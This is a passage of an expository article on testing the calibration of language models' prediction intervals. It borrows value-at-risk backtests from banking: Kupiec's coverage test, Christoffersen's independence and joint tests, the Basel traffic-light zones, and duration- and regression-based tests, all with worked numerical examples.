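# Testing the prediction intervals of language models with value-at-risk backtests

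## Prediction intervals, value-at-risk and what a backtest checks

A prediction interval is a range with a stated probability that an unknown quantity will fall within it. Language models produce such intervals when asked, and sometimes when not asked. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), whose *QuantSightBench* is a set of 1,000 forecasting questions drawn from news articles, note that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answers a question about Montreal's population in 2027 with a range even when nobody requests one. Suppose the answer is "between 4.5 and 5 million, with 90% confidence" (the figures are invented). A statistical office will later publish a count that falls inside or outside the range, but that one result can't settle whether 90% was the right probability.

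Banks have had the same difficulty for decades with value-at-risk, a limit that their trading losses should exceed only with a stated small probability. They check it with a backtest, which compares past forecasts with what then happened. The statistical tests developed for backtesting need only a list of intervals and a list of outcomes, so they can also be used outside finance.

An interval's nominal level is the probability attached to it, 90% in the Montreal example. An outcome is a hit if it falls inside the interval and a miss if it falls outside. The miss sequence lists each miss as 1 and each hit as 0, in the order in which the outcomes became known, for instance 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 0. Coverage is the share of outcomes that are hits, here eight out of ten.

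A forecaster can achieve perfect coverage by always answering "between minus infinity and plus infinity", as Qin and Andriushchenko point out, but such an interval is useless. Forecasters therefore also care about sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are, whether or not they are right. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual rule for choosing between two sets of intervals that both have the right coverage, which is to prefer the shorter set because its forecaster presumably had better information. The rule does not apply when one set is shorter and the other has better coverage, and much of the paper is about how hard that comparison is.

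### Why one miss proves nothing and a long record can

A correct 90% interval misses one time in ten. If Montreal's population turns out to be 5.1 million, outside the interval, the forecaster may have been overconfident, or may have been well calibrated and hit the one case in ten. Ten forecasts are not much more informative, because a forecaster whose 90% intervals are exactly right will still miss two or more times about 26% of the time. A miss rate of 20% or more over a hundred forecasts is much stronger evidence of overconfidence, because correct intervals produce that many misses only about 0.2% of the time.

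The null hypothesis is the claim being tested, in this case that each interval has a 90% chance of containing the outcome. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a record at least as far from expectation as the one observed. For 20 misses in 100 intervals, the p-value is about 0.002 when only an excess of misses counts. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the forecaster is well calibrated, and a high p-value does not establish good calibration, because the record may be too short to reveal a problem.

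The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a forecaster who is in fact miscalibrated. If a model's "90%" intervals cover only 80% of outcomes, a test that rejects at 16 or more misses in 100 forecasts catches the model about 87% of the time, and wrongly rejects a calibrated one about 4% of the time. With ten forecasts, the threshold must be four misses to keep false alarms under 5%. The test then catches the miscalibrated model only about 12% of the time, so a pass is very little evidence that a model is calibrated.

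This arithmetic assumes that misses are independent. If a sudden change in immigration policy makes fifteen population forecasts miss together, those misses are much weaker evidence than fifteen unrelated ones. This is one reason to keep the whole miss sequence, not just the total.

### Value-at-risk as a one-sided interval

A bank with a one-day, 99% value-at-risk of $10 million expects to lose more than that on only 1% of trading days. The figure doesn't limit how much the bank could lose on those days, although people sometimes describe it as the maximum loss. Statistically, it is a quantile, a value below which a stated share of the probability lies. *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) also describes it as an interval forecast of the lower 1% tail of the bank's returns. The corresponding prediction interval for tomorrow's result has a nominal level of 99% and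 runs from a $10 million loss upward without limit, so a bigger loss counts as a miss.

The natural way to build the Montreal range is from two quantiles, with the 5% quantile as the lower bound and the 95% quantile as the upper bound. This leaves a 5% chance of a miss on each side. Each bound alone works like a value-at-risk limit, the lower one for numbers that are too small and the upper one for numbers that are too large.

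That even split is a choice, however. Askanazi and colleagues stress that a 90% interval may put 5% in each tail, 2% in one and 8% in the other, or any other division of the 10%, and that a reader who sees only the interval and its nominal level cannot tell which. The same is true of an interval from a language model whose instructions mention only "90%". A test that pools misses on both sides is fair to any such interval, but a test of the lower bound alone is fair only if the prompt asked for the 5% quantile.

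### Why banks and their supervisors began to backtest

In the early 1990s, many banks were already comparing their daily profits and losses with the output of their risk models for their own purposes. Supervisors became interested in these comparisons when they considered letting the models determine how much capital a bank must hold. According to a paper from the international Basle (now Basel) Committee on Banking Supervision, banks argued that their own models measured market risk far more accurately than the proposed standard method, and that calculating the risk twice would be costly duplication. The Committee studied the use of banks' models to set capital requirements during 1994 and adopted it in January 1996.

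Under this arrangement, a bank could reduce its capital requirement by understating its risk, and regulators used backtesting to discourage this. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) calls it the best available way to build suitable incentives into the scheme. As Lopez describes the American version, which took effect in January 1998, a bank's capital requirement was in most cases a multiple of its own average value-at-risk, and the multiplier rose from three toward four as misses accumulated over the previous 250 trading days. A bank that understated its risk would miss more often and so face a higher multiplier.

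The comparison counts how often trading results fall outside the limit. Over 200 trading days, the Basle Committee explains, a 99% limit should cover 198 results on average and leave two misses. The Committee acknowledged that such a count can establish little. If a supervisor rejects any model with seven or more misses in 250 days, a model whose limits really cover only 97% of days will still pass 37.5% of the time, so the test's power against it is 62.5%. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the correct 99% limit is nearly 25% larger than that model's limit.

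There was also a dispute about which results to compare the limits with. Value-at-risk describes a portfolio that stays fixed for the day, whereas a bank's actual result includes fees and the effects of trading during the day. The Committee urged banks to develop comparisons with both the actual results and the results that the unchanged portfolio would have produced. Ambiguous questions cause the same kind of problem when backtesting a language model. For example, the city of Montreal has fewer than two million inhabitants and its metropolitan area has more than four million, so a question about Montreal's population that doesn't specify which it means can produce a miss unrelated to the model's confidence.

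The best-known tests of miss sequences come from Christoffersen (1998), *Evaluating interval forecasts*. The tests have long been associated with value-at-risk, but the paper is about interval forecasts in general, with exchange-rate forecasting as the application. Christoffersen objects that most earlier work checked only overall coverage and assumed that the typical size of forecast errors was constant, even where it plainly was not. Lopez explains that a limit that ignores changes in volatility can have the right coverage over a whole year but be too tight in turbulent weeks and too loose in calm ones. Christoffersen's tests therefore examine both how often misses occur and whether they depend on one another.

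These tests can easily be applied to language models. Weron's *CHRISTOF*, a small program that runs them, takes two inputs: a series of ones and zeros recording whether each outcome fell inside its prediction interval, and the probability with which it should have. (Weron writes 1 for a hit, the reverse of the convention above.) Neither input is specific to finance. However, the source of the intervals does need care.

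### Three ways to get an interval from a language model

The direct way to get an interval from a language model is to ask for one. In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) set a confidence level and asked the model for two numbers, telling it how "sure that the answer falls between the lower and upper bounds" it should be. *QuantSightBench* uses the same approach, with 90% as its standard level. This produces a stated interval, meaning one whose bounds appear in the model's answer.

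Another way to get an interval is to ask for a single number many times and see how the answers scatter. Language models choose each token (a word, part of a word or a digit) partly at random, so repeated requests give different numbers. Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, drew 50 answers for each quantity and took the middle 95% of them as the interval. That leaves little more than one draw beyond each bound, so the bounds depend on a few extreme answers. More draws would help, but they take time and money because the model generates every number token by token. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tried to avoid this expense. They drew 100 answers per question from the open model Llama-2-7B and trained a small separate network to predict the quantiles of those answers, and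 so the sampled interval, from the model's internal activity before it had written a digit.

The remaining method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, instead of sampling. Requeima and colleagues calculate the probability of a number between 1.0 and 1.1 by multiplying the probabilities of "1", of a decimal point after "1", and of "0" after "1.". An end marker after each number distinguishes 12 from 120 and 1,200, which begin with the same digits. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) used a simpler version in *LLMs are Overconfident*. They posed estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and asked for the answer as a power of ten so that it would fit in one token. They then collected candidate answers, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passed the nominal level, and used the smallest and largest as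 the bounds. This works only if the provider discloses enough of the probabilities, which was true of only one commercial model in their study, GPT-4o mini.

Intervals from sampling and from token probabilities should agree, because the samples are drawn from those probabilities, and Requeima and colleagues found a close match. The intervals a model states when asked can differ from the sampled ones. If a model returns the same wrong number in all 50 draws, its sampled interval has zero width, but the same model might state wide bounds.

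The measured differences between methods can be large, and they don't always favor the same method. On the puzzles of Epstein and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's stated 90% intervals covered the answer 63% of the time, and those from its token probabilities covered it 85% of the time. The token-probability intervals were wider, though, and did worse at this level on the interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the interval's width (33.3 against 27.9, where lower is better). *BehaviorBench* (2026), a collection of behavioral-science tasks, tested how well models reproduce the spread of answers in a human population. Most general-purpose models came closer when they wrote out the whole distribution than when it was assembled from repeated individual answers. The two results are compatible because describing a population is a different task from bounding one unknown number. Together they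 are a good reason not to treat evidence about one kind of interval as evidence about another.

The meaning of a failed backtest depends on how the interval was obtained. If the model stated the interval, the bounds that failed were part of its answer. If a researcher chose the level and computed the bounds from repeated draws or from the model's probabilities, the failure may come from the number of draws or from how the probabilities were converted to a range.

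### What overconfidence means for a range

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy separate three things psychologists call "overconfidence": overestimating one's own performance, overplacing oneself relative to others, and excessive precision in one's beliefs. These do not always occur together. They report that on difficult tasks, people overestimate how well they did but wrongly believe they did worse than others.

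Intervals that are too narrow for their nominal level show overprecision. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, note that people's 90% intervals contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. An overprecise forecaster need not overrate their own ability. Someone may admit to knowing little about Montreal and still answer a question about it with a range half as wide as it should be.

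Stating high confidence in a single answer is also different from setting the bounds of a range. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put true-or-false, multiple-choice and other questions to 11 models. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were correct. They were overconfident on hard logic problems and mostly underconfident on easy science questions, so the average is weak evidence of how the same models would set the bounds of a range.

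In one task, which resembles giving a prediction interval, the researchers told the models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the age of death and estimate how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For the one-year range, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, but the real chance was 9.6% according to life tables. With a prediction interval, the model is instead given the probability and has to choose the width, and a model could be better at one than at the other.

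Whether an interval is too narrow depends on how accurate the forecaster is. Soll and colleagues describe overprecision as putting more probability near a favored answer than one's accuracy justifies. A range half a million people wide for Montreal's population is overconfident if the forecaster's central guesses are usually off by a million, but needlessly cautious if they are usually off by ten thousand.

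## Testing whether misses are as frequent as promised

Suppose a language model gives 100 ranges at 90% confidence and 16 of the outcomes fall outside their ranges. Only ten misses would be expected, and a test can help judge whether the six extra are more than bad luck. *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* (Kupiec, 1995), a Federal Reserve discussion paper written with banks in mind, provides the standard test. It compares how well the promised miss rate of 10% fits the results with how well the observed rate of 16% does.

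### Deriving the test

Suppose a record has n intervals, of which x miss, and the promised miss rate is p, which is 0.10 for 90% intervals. If each interval misses with probability p, independently of the others, any particular sequence with x misses has probability pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. Multiplying this by the number of sequences with x misses gives the binomial probability of x misses, which statisticians call the likelihood of p given the record. For 16 misses in 100 intervals at a miss rate of 10%, it is 1.93%.

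A low likelihood means little on its own. Even ten misses, the most probable count, turn up only 13% of the time. Kupiec's test therefore compares the likelihood at the promised rate with the highest likelihood that any rate could give. The rate that makes 16 misses in 100 most probable is the observed one, 16%, and it gives that count a probability of 10.8%. The observed rate thus explains the record 5.6 times as well as the promised rate does. (The number of possible sequences appears in both probabilities and cancels.)

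The test statistic, LR for "likelihood ratio", is twice the natural logarithm of this ratio:

LR = 2 × [ x ln( (x/n) / p ) + (n − x) ln( (1 − x/n) / (1 − p) ) ]

In the example, 16 × ln(0.16/0.10) is 7.520 and 84 × ln(0.84/0.90) is −5.795. The statistic is twice their sum, or 3.45. It is zero when the observed miss rate equals the promised rate, and it grows as the observed rate rises above or falls below the promised rate.

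If p is correct and n is large, LR, which is twice the logarithm of the ratio, behaves approximately like the square of a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1). This distribution is called chi-squared. It has one degree of freedom because the two explanations differ in one number, the miss rate. A standard normal variable lies more than 1.96 from zero 5% of the time, and 1.96 squared is 3.84, so a test that rejects whenever LR exceeds 3.84 should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time.

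### A hundred intervals, then a thousand

The test accepts anything from 5 to 16 misses. Sixteen misses give a statistic of 3.45, which is below the cutoff of 3.84, while seventeen give 4.60 and fail. Five misses give 3.34 and pass, but four give 5.06 and fail because the ranges look too wide. Since misses come in whole numbers, the false-alarm rate of this rule is 4.4%, not exactly 5%.

A forecaster who promised 90% coverage and delivered 84% over 100 intervals passes the test. If 84% is also the forecaster's true long-run coverage, a new set of 100 intervals will pass about 57% of the time.

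Whether 16 misses are too many also depends on the formula. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, describes a simpler test that divides the gap between the observed and promised miss rates by the standard deviation of the observed rate. Here the gap is 6 percentage points and the standard deviation is 3, which gives 2.0, just over the cutoff of 1.96. This test therefore rejects a record that Kupiec's test accepts. The two agree more closely as n grows, but with 100 forecasts an evaluator should choose between them before seeing the count. Campbell points out that the simpler test also works when there are no misses, whereas Kupiec's formula then includes the logarithm of zero. The usual fix is to treat 0 × ln 0 as zero.

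More forecasts narrow the accepted range. The last three rows below come from Kupiec's table, as reproduced in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk Models*, a thesis on these methods.

| 90% intervals | Accepted misses | Accepted miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 to 16 | 5.0% to 16.0% |
| 255 | 17 to 35 | 6.7% to 13.7% |
| 510 | 39 to 64 | 7.6% to 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 82 to 119 | 8.2% to 11.9% |

With 1,000 intervals, a miss rate of 16% gives a statistic of 34.5, ten times the earlier value, and the test clearly rejects the promised miss rate. Smaller faults are still hard to detect. A forecaster whose true coverage is 88% will fail the test on 1,000 intervals only about half the time.

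Forecasters outside finance already use the test on two-sided intervals. *On-line conformalized neural networks ensembles for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (2024), for example, applies it to intervals for the next day's electricity prices.

### The Basel traffic lights

Bank supervisors also count misses, but they impose stricter consequences as the count rises. The Basle Committee's 1996 framework counts misses of 99% limits over the last 250 trading days, for which an accurate model produces 2.5 misses on average. A bank with up to four misses is in the green zone, one with five to nine is in the yellow zone, and one with ten or more is in the red zone. The yellow zone starts at the smallest count for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many misses or fewer. The red zone starts where this chance reaches 99.99%.

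The Basel Committee rejected a single cutoff because any cutoff would either reject too many accurate models or pass too many inaccurate ones. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* reports that if supervisors rejected every model with five or more misses, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and pass 43.9% of models whose limits cover only 98% of days. If they rejected only models with ten or more misses, they would reject almost no accurate models but pass 77.9% of models with 97% coverage.

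The zone determines the multiplier in a bank's capital requirement. The table shows the 1996 and current multipliers, and the chance that an accurate 99% limit produces each count.

| Misses in 250 days | Zone | Chance if accurate | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89.2% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 6.7% | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 2.7% | 3.50 | 1.76 |
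| 7 | Yellow | 1.0% | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.3% | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.1% | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Under the 1996 rules, a bank whose ten-day value-at-risk averaged $10 million would usually need $30 million of capital in the green zone, $34 million after five misses and $40 million in the red zone, not counting a separate charge for credit risk. The Committee chose these increases to offset the apparent understatement of risk. Five misses in 250 days suggest that the limit covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a 99% limit is about 1.14 times as large as a 98% one, and raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 roughly makes up that difference.

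In the yellow zone, the bank could avoid the increase by showing that its model was sound and that it had been unlucky. In the red zone, the increase was meant to be automatic, but the Committee allowed one rare exception, for a major market upheaval that caused many misses for the same reason.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective since January 2023, keeps the zones and their boundaries, the 250 days and the 99% limit, but renames the yellow zone amber. The multipliers are lower, but the proportional penalty is practically unchanged, with five misses adding about 13% and ten adding a third. The multiplier now applies to expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, although the backtest still counts value-at-risk misses.

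The current text also requires banks to count misses separately against their actual results and against those of an unchanged portfolio, and the larger count decides the zone. If a bank cannot compute its limit or its result for a day, that day counts as a miss. A similar rule for language models would count a refusal to give a range as a miss, which would stop a model from improving its record by declining hard questions. It would also combine two different failings in one number, so refusals should also be counted separately. The rule for individual trading desks is simpler. A desk with more than 12 misses at 99%, or more than 30 at 97.5%, over 12 months must calculate its capital by the standard method instead of its own model.

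For 100 intervals at 90%, the Committee's rule for drawing the boundaries puts up to 14 misses in the green zone, 15 to 22 in the yellow zone and 23 or more in the red zone. The zones penalize only an excess of misses, so a bank with no misses is in the green zone. This makes sense for a supervisor worried about too little capital. But a language model whose 90% intervals contain all 100 outcomes is also miscalibrated, and Kupiec's test rejects it.

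### Testing each bound separately

The total number of misses can be exactly right even when both bounds are badly placed. Suppose a model gives 100 ranges at 90%, meant to leave 5% of outcomes on each side, and ten outcomes miss, all of them above the upper bound. Kupiec's statistic for the total is zero, because ten misses were expected.

The test can also be applied to each bound separately, with p = 0.05. The upper bound has ten misses instead of the expected five, which gives a statistic of 4.13. The lower bound has none, which gives 10.26. Both statistics exceed the critical value of 3.84. An accurate lower bound would have no misses in 100 forecasts only 0.6% of the time. If misses were equally likely on either side, all ten would fall on the same side only one time in 512.

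The ranges are about wide enough, but they are biased low. A model that relies on old census figures could easily produce this pattern for growing cities. Moving its ranges up would correct the bias, while widening them would reduce the misses at the top but leave even more unused room at the bottom.

Running two tests increases the chance of a false alarm. To keep the overall rate near 5%, an evaluator can run each test at the 2.5% level, which raises the cutoff to 5.02. In the example, the ten upper misses would then pass, and the evidence of bias would come from the absence of lower misses.

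Lopsided misses also occur with methods designed to get the total right, such as conformal prediction methods, which set the bounds of new intervals using the errors of earlier forecasts. In simulations with skewed data, *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) found that standard conformal intervals had satisfactory total coverage but missed too often below and too rarely above. Calibrating each side separately corrected the excess misses below but made the intervals slightly wider. *Geometry of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals* (2026) tests several methods on data including wildfire sizes, and reports lower and upper misses separately because some of the methods guarantee only the total.

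*Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (2025) runs Kupiec's test on the lower bounds of 95% intervals for financial returns, but treats the results as diagnostics, because calibrating a method to 95% coverage overall does not guarantee that 2.5% of returns will fall below the lower bound. Likewise, if a prompt asks a language model only for "90%" intervals, ten misses on one side do not violate that requirement, though a reader can still use them to decide which way to adjust the model's ranges.

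### What the count leaves out

Kupiec's test gets weaker as the nominal level rises. With 100 intervals at 99%, it accepts up to three misses, so a forecaster who misses 3% of the time, three times the promised rate, fails only about 35% of the time. At 90%, a forecaster who misses 30% of the time would almost certainly fail on the same number of questions. More data makes the test stronger. Campbell reports Kupiec's calculation that when a bank's 99% limits cover only 97% of days, the test detects the problem 65% of the time with one year of daily data and roughly 90% of the time with two. Kupiec also proposed a test based only on the wait until the first miss, which is weaker still. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk Models* notes that a 99% limit passes this test even if the first miss comes on day seven.

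Most of the information about calibration is in the misses, and intervals at high levels produce few of them. According to Kupiec's table, 1,000 intervals at 99% pass with 5 to 16 misses, the same range as for 100 intervals at 90%, because both sets contain ten misses on average. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) also proves that any method of choosing between two forecasters by their interval scores needs a certain number of misses to tell them apart reliably, however many forecasts it takes to collect them. An evaluator with only a few hundred questions will therefore learn more about a model's calibration from 80% or 90% intervals than from 99% ones, although good results at 90% don't guarantee good results at higher levels.

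The test doesn't measure the width of the ranges either. A forecaster who gave only enormous ranges would fail for having too few misses. But one who answered 90 population questions with "between zero and a trillion" and another ten with "between one and two people" would miss ten times in 100 and get a perfect statistic of zero.

The test also doesn't measure how far outside the range an outcome fell. A population one person above the upper bound counts the same as one a million above it. The Basle Committee advised supervisors to worry more about losses far beyond the limit, and Lopez turned this into a score that gives each miss one point plus the square of its distance from the limit. Lopez tried it on simulated portfolios whose volatility changed over time, with 250 days in each record. One of the faulty models had the right average volatility but treated it as constant. This model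 scored worse than the true one in 41.3% of the simulations when only the number of misses counted, and in 56.1% when distance counted too. The score can rank forecasters, but it has no natural cutoff like 3.84 for passing or failing them.

The likelihood-ratio test of total misses ignores the order in which they occur. Ten misses in a row and ten misses scattered over 100 forecasts give the same statistic. As a result, the test rejected the same faulty model, whose misses bunch in turbulent periods, in only 21.4% of the simulations.

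The 3.84 cutoff also depends on the misses being independent. When one surprise can cause many misses at once, the count varies more from one record to the next than the binomial formula implies, so even a well-calibrated forecaster will fail the test more than 5% of the time.

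## Testing whether misses are independent

Suppose two language models each give a 90% interval for next week's petrol price, every week for 200 weeks. Both miss 20 times, the expected number, so Kupiec's statistic is zero for both. The first model's misses are scattered across the period, while the second's fall in four runs of five weeks in a row. A haulage company that budgeted with the second model's intervals would have found them wrong for more than a month at a time.

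### Why a good forecaster's misses are unpredictable

A 90% interval should have a 10% chance of missing, given everything the forecaster knew when issuing it, including whether last week's interval missed. The chance should be 10% after a hit, after a miss, and after five misses in a row. If it is 80% after a miss, anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict the next miss, and the forecaster should have given a wider interval after the first one.

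Let Mₜ be 1 if interval t misses and 0 if it hits, and let p be the promised miss rate. Conditional coverage means that the probability of Mₜ = 1 is p, given the information available at time t − 1, including all earlier results. Two misses in a row therefore have probability p², or 1% for 90% intervals. Conditional coverage implies that misses are independent, which Kupiec's test has to assume.

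Misses can be independent even when the outcomes are not. Petrol prices can be calm for months and then swing wildly for several weeks, and a good forecaster gives wider intervals in those weeks. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (Gordy and McNeil, 2019) describes the general result behind this, which dates from 1952. An outcome's position in its forecast distribution is the probability the forecaster gave to a smaller value. If the forecast distributions are correct and continuous, these positions are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, even if the outcomes follow no stable pattern. A miss is an outcome whose position lies in one of the tails outside the interval, so the misses are independent too.

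The argument requires each outcome to be known before the forecaster issues the next interval. Its converse is false, because misses can look independent even when the forecaster ignores useful information. For example, a model might give intervals that are too narrow before public holidays and slightly too wide in other weeks. Its past misses might then be little help in predicting the next one, even though the dates of the holidays would help.

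### Counting what follows a hit and what follows a miss

Christoffersen's independence test compares the miss rate just after a miss with the miss rate just after a hit. The evaluator counts four kinds of consecutive pair in the record: hits followed by a hit (n₀₀), hits followed by a miss (n₀₁), misses followed by a hit (n₁₀) and misses followed by a miss (n₁₁). For example, the ten-item sequence 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 0, where 1 marks a miss, contains nine pairs, with n₀₀ = 5, n₀₁ = 2, n₁₀ = 2 and n₁₁ = 0.

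These counts give three miss rates:

- after a hit, π₀₁ = n₀₁ / (n₀₀ + n₀₁)
- after a miss, π₁₁ = n₁₁ / (n₁₀ + n₁₁)
- overall, π = (n₀₁ + n₁₁) / (n₀₀ + n₀₁ + n₁₀ + n₁₁)

The test compares two explanations of the record. If misses are independent, a single rate applies everywhere, and the likelihood is highest when that rate is π. The alternative allows one rate after hits and another after misses. This makes the record a Markov chain, a sequence in which the chance of each result depends only on the result just before it. The likelihood of the chain, given the first result, is

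(1 − π₀₁)ⁿ⁰⁰ × π₀₁ⁿ⁰¹ × (1 − π₁₁)ⁿ¹⁰ × π₁₁ⁿ¹¹

where the exponents are the four counts. As in Kupiec's test, the statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods:

LR(independence) = 2 × [ n₀₀ ln( (1 − π₀₁) / (1 − π) ) + n₀₁ ln( π₀₁ / π ) + n₁₀ ln( (1 − π₁₁) / (1 − π) ) + n₁₁ ln( π₁₁ / π ) ]

The alternative has one more miss rate than independence does, so the statistic again has one degree of freedom and a 5% cutoff of 3.84. The formula doesn't include the nominal miss rate p, so a model whose 90% intervals miss half the time can still pass if they miss as often after a hit as after a miss.

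### Three records with 20 misses

The table gives the counts for the two petrol-price models and for a third record in which no two misses are adjacent. Each record has 199 pairs. All three begin and end with a hit, so they have the same overall miss rate of 20/199, or 10.05%.

| Record | Hit, then hit | Hit, then miss | Miss, then hit | Miss, then miss | Independence statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
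| Scattered misses | 161 | 18 | 18 | 2 | 0.00 |
| Four runs of five | 175 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 71.5 |
| No adjacent misses | 159 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 4.48 |

In the scattered record, the model misses 18 out of 179 times after a hit (10.06%) and 2 out of 20 times after a miss (10%). These rates are almost identical, so allowing them to differ barely improves the fit, and the statistic is practically zero.

In the record with four runs, the model misses only 4 times out of 179 after a hit, or 2.2%, but 16 times out of 20 after a miss, or 80%. The four terms of the formula are:

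- 175 × ln(0.9777 / 0.8995) = 14.58
- 4 × ln(0.0223 / 0.1005) = −6.01
- 4 × ln(0.2 / 0.8995) = −6.01
- 16 × ln(0.8 / 0.1005) = 33.19

Twice their sum is about 71.5, far above 3.84. The model's "90%" intervals cover the price about 98% of the time after a hit and 20% of the time after a miss. Because hits are much more common than misses, overall coverage still averages about 90%.

The record with no adjacent misses also fails, because its miss rate after a miss is zero, below the overall rate. The test can reject independence when misses are either more or less likely after a miss, so the statistic alone doesn't show that misses cluster. An evaluator also has to check whether π₁₁ is higher or lower than π₀₁.

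Such even spacing is not very unusual. About 12% of the ways to arrange 20 misses among 200 results have no two misses next to each other. Another 3% or so have five or more adjacent pairs, enough for the test to reject for clustering. With exactly 20 misses in 200 forecasts, the 3.84 cutoff therefore gives a false alarm about 15% of the time, three times the intended rate. The chi-squared approximation is poor here because n₁₁ has only a few likely values. An evaluator who cares only about clustering can instead count adjacent pairs and reject at five or more, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 3%. The record with four runs has 16 adjacent pairs, which would almost never happen by chance.

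### Combining the two tests

Christoffersen's joint test checks coverage and independence together. It compares the promised rate p, applied everywhere, with separate rates after hits and after misses. This comparison can be split into two steps. Going from p to the observed overall rate π gives Kupiec's statistic, and going from π to the two separate rates gives the independence statistic. The logarithms add, so the joint statistic is the sum of the two:

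LR(joint) = LR(Kupiec) + LR(independence)

(The sum is exact if both tests leave out the first result, which has no predecessor. In a long record, including it in Kupiec's test makes little difference.)

The null hypothesis fixes the miss rate at the promised rate, while the alternative estimates two rates, so the joint statistic has two degrees of freedom and a 5% cutoff of 5.99. The p-value is e raised to the power of minus half the statistic. The joint statistic is almost zero for the scattered record and 71.5 for the record with four runs. These values equal their independence statistics because both records have a Kupiec statistic of zero.

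The joint test can disagree with the separate ones. The record of 16 misses in 100 has a Kupiec statistic of 3.45. If its independence statistic were 3.00, it would pass both separate tests but fail the joint test, because the two statistics add up to 6.45. The record with no adjacent misses fails the independence test with a statistic of 4.48. It passes the joint test because its miss count exactly matches the expected count, which adds nothing to the joint statistic, and the joint test has a higher cutoff.

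*Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (Alswaidan, Jin and Varner, 2026) reports a real case of this kind. It compares several ways of setting value-at-risk limits for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over 572 trading days from January 2024 to April 2026. One set of 99% limits produced six misses, close to the expected 5.7. Its Kupiec statistic was 0.01 and its independence statistic was 3.97, giving a joint statistic of 3.98 with a p-value of 0.14. One pair of consecutive misses among the six is enough to produce that independence statistic. With so few misses, moving one of them by a day can change the result of the independence test.

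For this reason, an evaluator should report all three statistics and the four counts, and should decide in advance which test settles the matter.

### Clusters in which the misses are not adjacent

Christoffersen's test uses only pairs of consecutive weeks, so it can fail to detect misses that are close together but not adjacent. Suppose a fourth petrol-price model also misses 20 times in 200 weeks, in four bursts of five misses. Two of the bursts run 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 and the other two run 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1. The bursts cover 34 weeks in total, and the other 166 weeks have no misses. But the pair counts are 161, 18, 18 and 2, the same as in the scattered record, so the independence statistic is again practically zero.

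Financial markets can produce this pattern. Tomlinson, Greenwood and Mucha-Kruczyński (2022), in *2T-POT Hawkes model for left- and right-tail conditional quantile forecasts*, point out that the S&P 500 had both extreme losses and extreme gains in March 2020. The index fell 9.5% on 12 March, and over the next four trading days it rose 9.3%, fell 12.0%, rose 6.0% and fell 5.2%. A value-at-risk limit of 5% would have given the sequence 1 0 1 0 1, with no adjacent misses. A two-sided interval from −5% to +5% would have missed on all five days. Pooling the misses on both sides can therefore reveal a cluster that would not show up in a test of one bound.

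The simplest remedy is to repeat the test with pairs two weeks apart. In the fourth model's record, 14 of the 20 misses are followed by another miss two weeks later, and the test statistic is 52.7. But few evaluators know the right gap in advance, and one who tries many gaps will eventually get a false alarm. Two other tests don't require choosing a single gap.

#### Measuring the gaps between misses

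Christoffersen and Pelletier (2004), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk: A Duration-Based Approach*, test the waiting times from one miss to the next. If every interval has the same chance p of a miss, independently of the past, the probability of waiting exactly d periods is

P(D = d) = p(1 − p)ᵈ⁻¹

If misses are independent and each forecast has the same probability p of a miss, the waiting time between misses follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p, or ten weeks for weekly 90% intervals. The chance of a miss next week is the same whether the last one was a week ago or a year ago. When misses cluster, there are more short waits and more very long ones than there would be if misses were independent.

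The fourth model's 20 misses have 19 waits between them. Two last one week, 14 last two weeks, and the remaining three last about 34 weeks each if the bursts are evenly spread. If the waits followed the geometric distribution, 19% of them, or about four, would last two weeks or less, but 16 do. Only 3% would last 34 weeks or more.

To turn this into a test, Christoffersen and Pelletier treat the waits as continuous and fit a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of a miss can change with the time since the last one. If the distribution's shape parameter b is 1, the chance is constant, as it should be. If b is below 1, a miss is most likely soon after the previous one, which indicates clustering. The test compares the likelihood at b = 1 with the likelihood at the best-fitting b. In their simulations, the duration tests detected faulty value-at-risk models considerably more often than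 the earlier tests did. However, a record needs at least two misses to contain one complete wait, so a year of 99% limits gives the test very little data.

#### Predicting misses with a regression

Engle and Manganelli (2004), in *CAViaR*, test directly whether anything the forecaster knew could have predicted the misses. Their dynamic quantile test is a regression, which finds the weighted combination of known quantities that best predicts an outcome. In the standard version that Alswaidan and colleagues use, the predictors are the last four results and the current value-at-risk limit, Vₜ:

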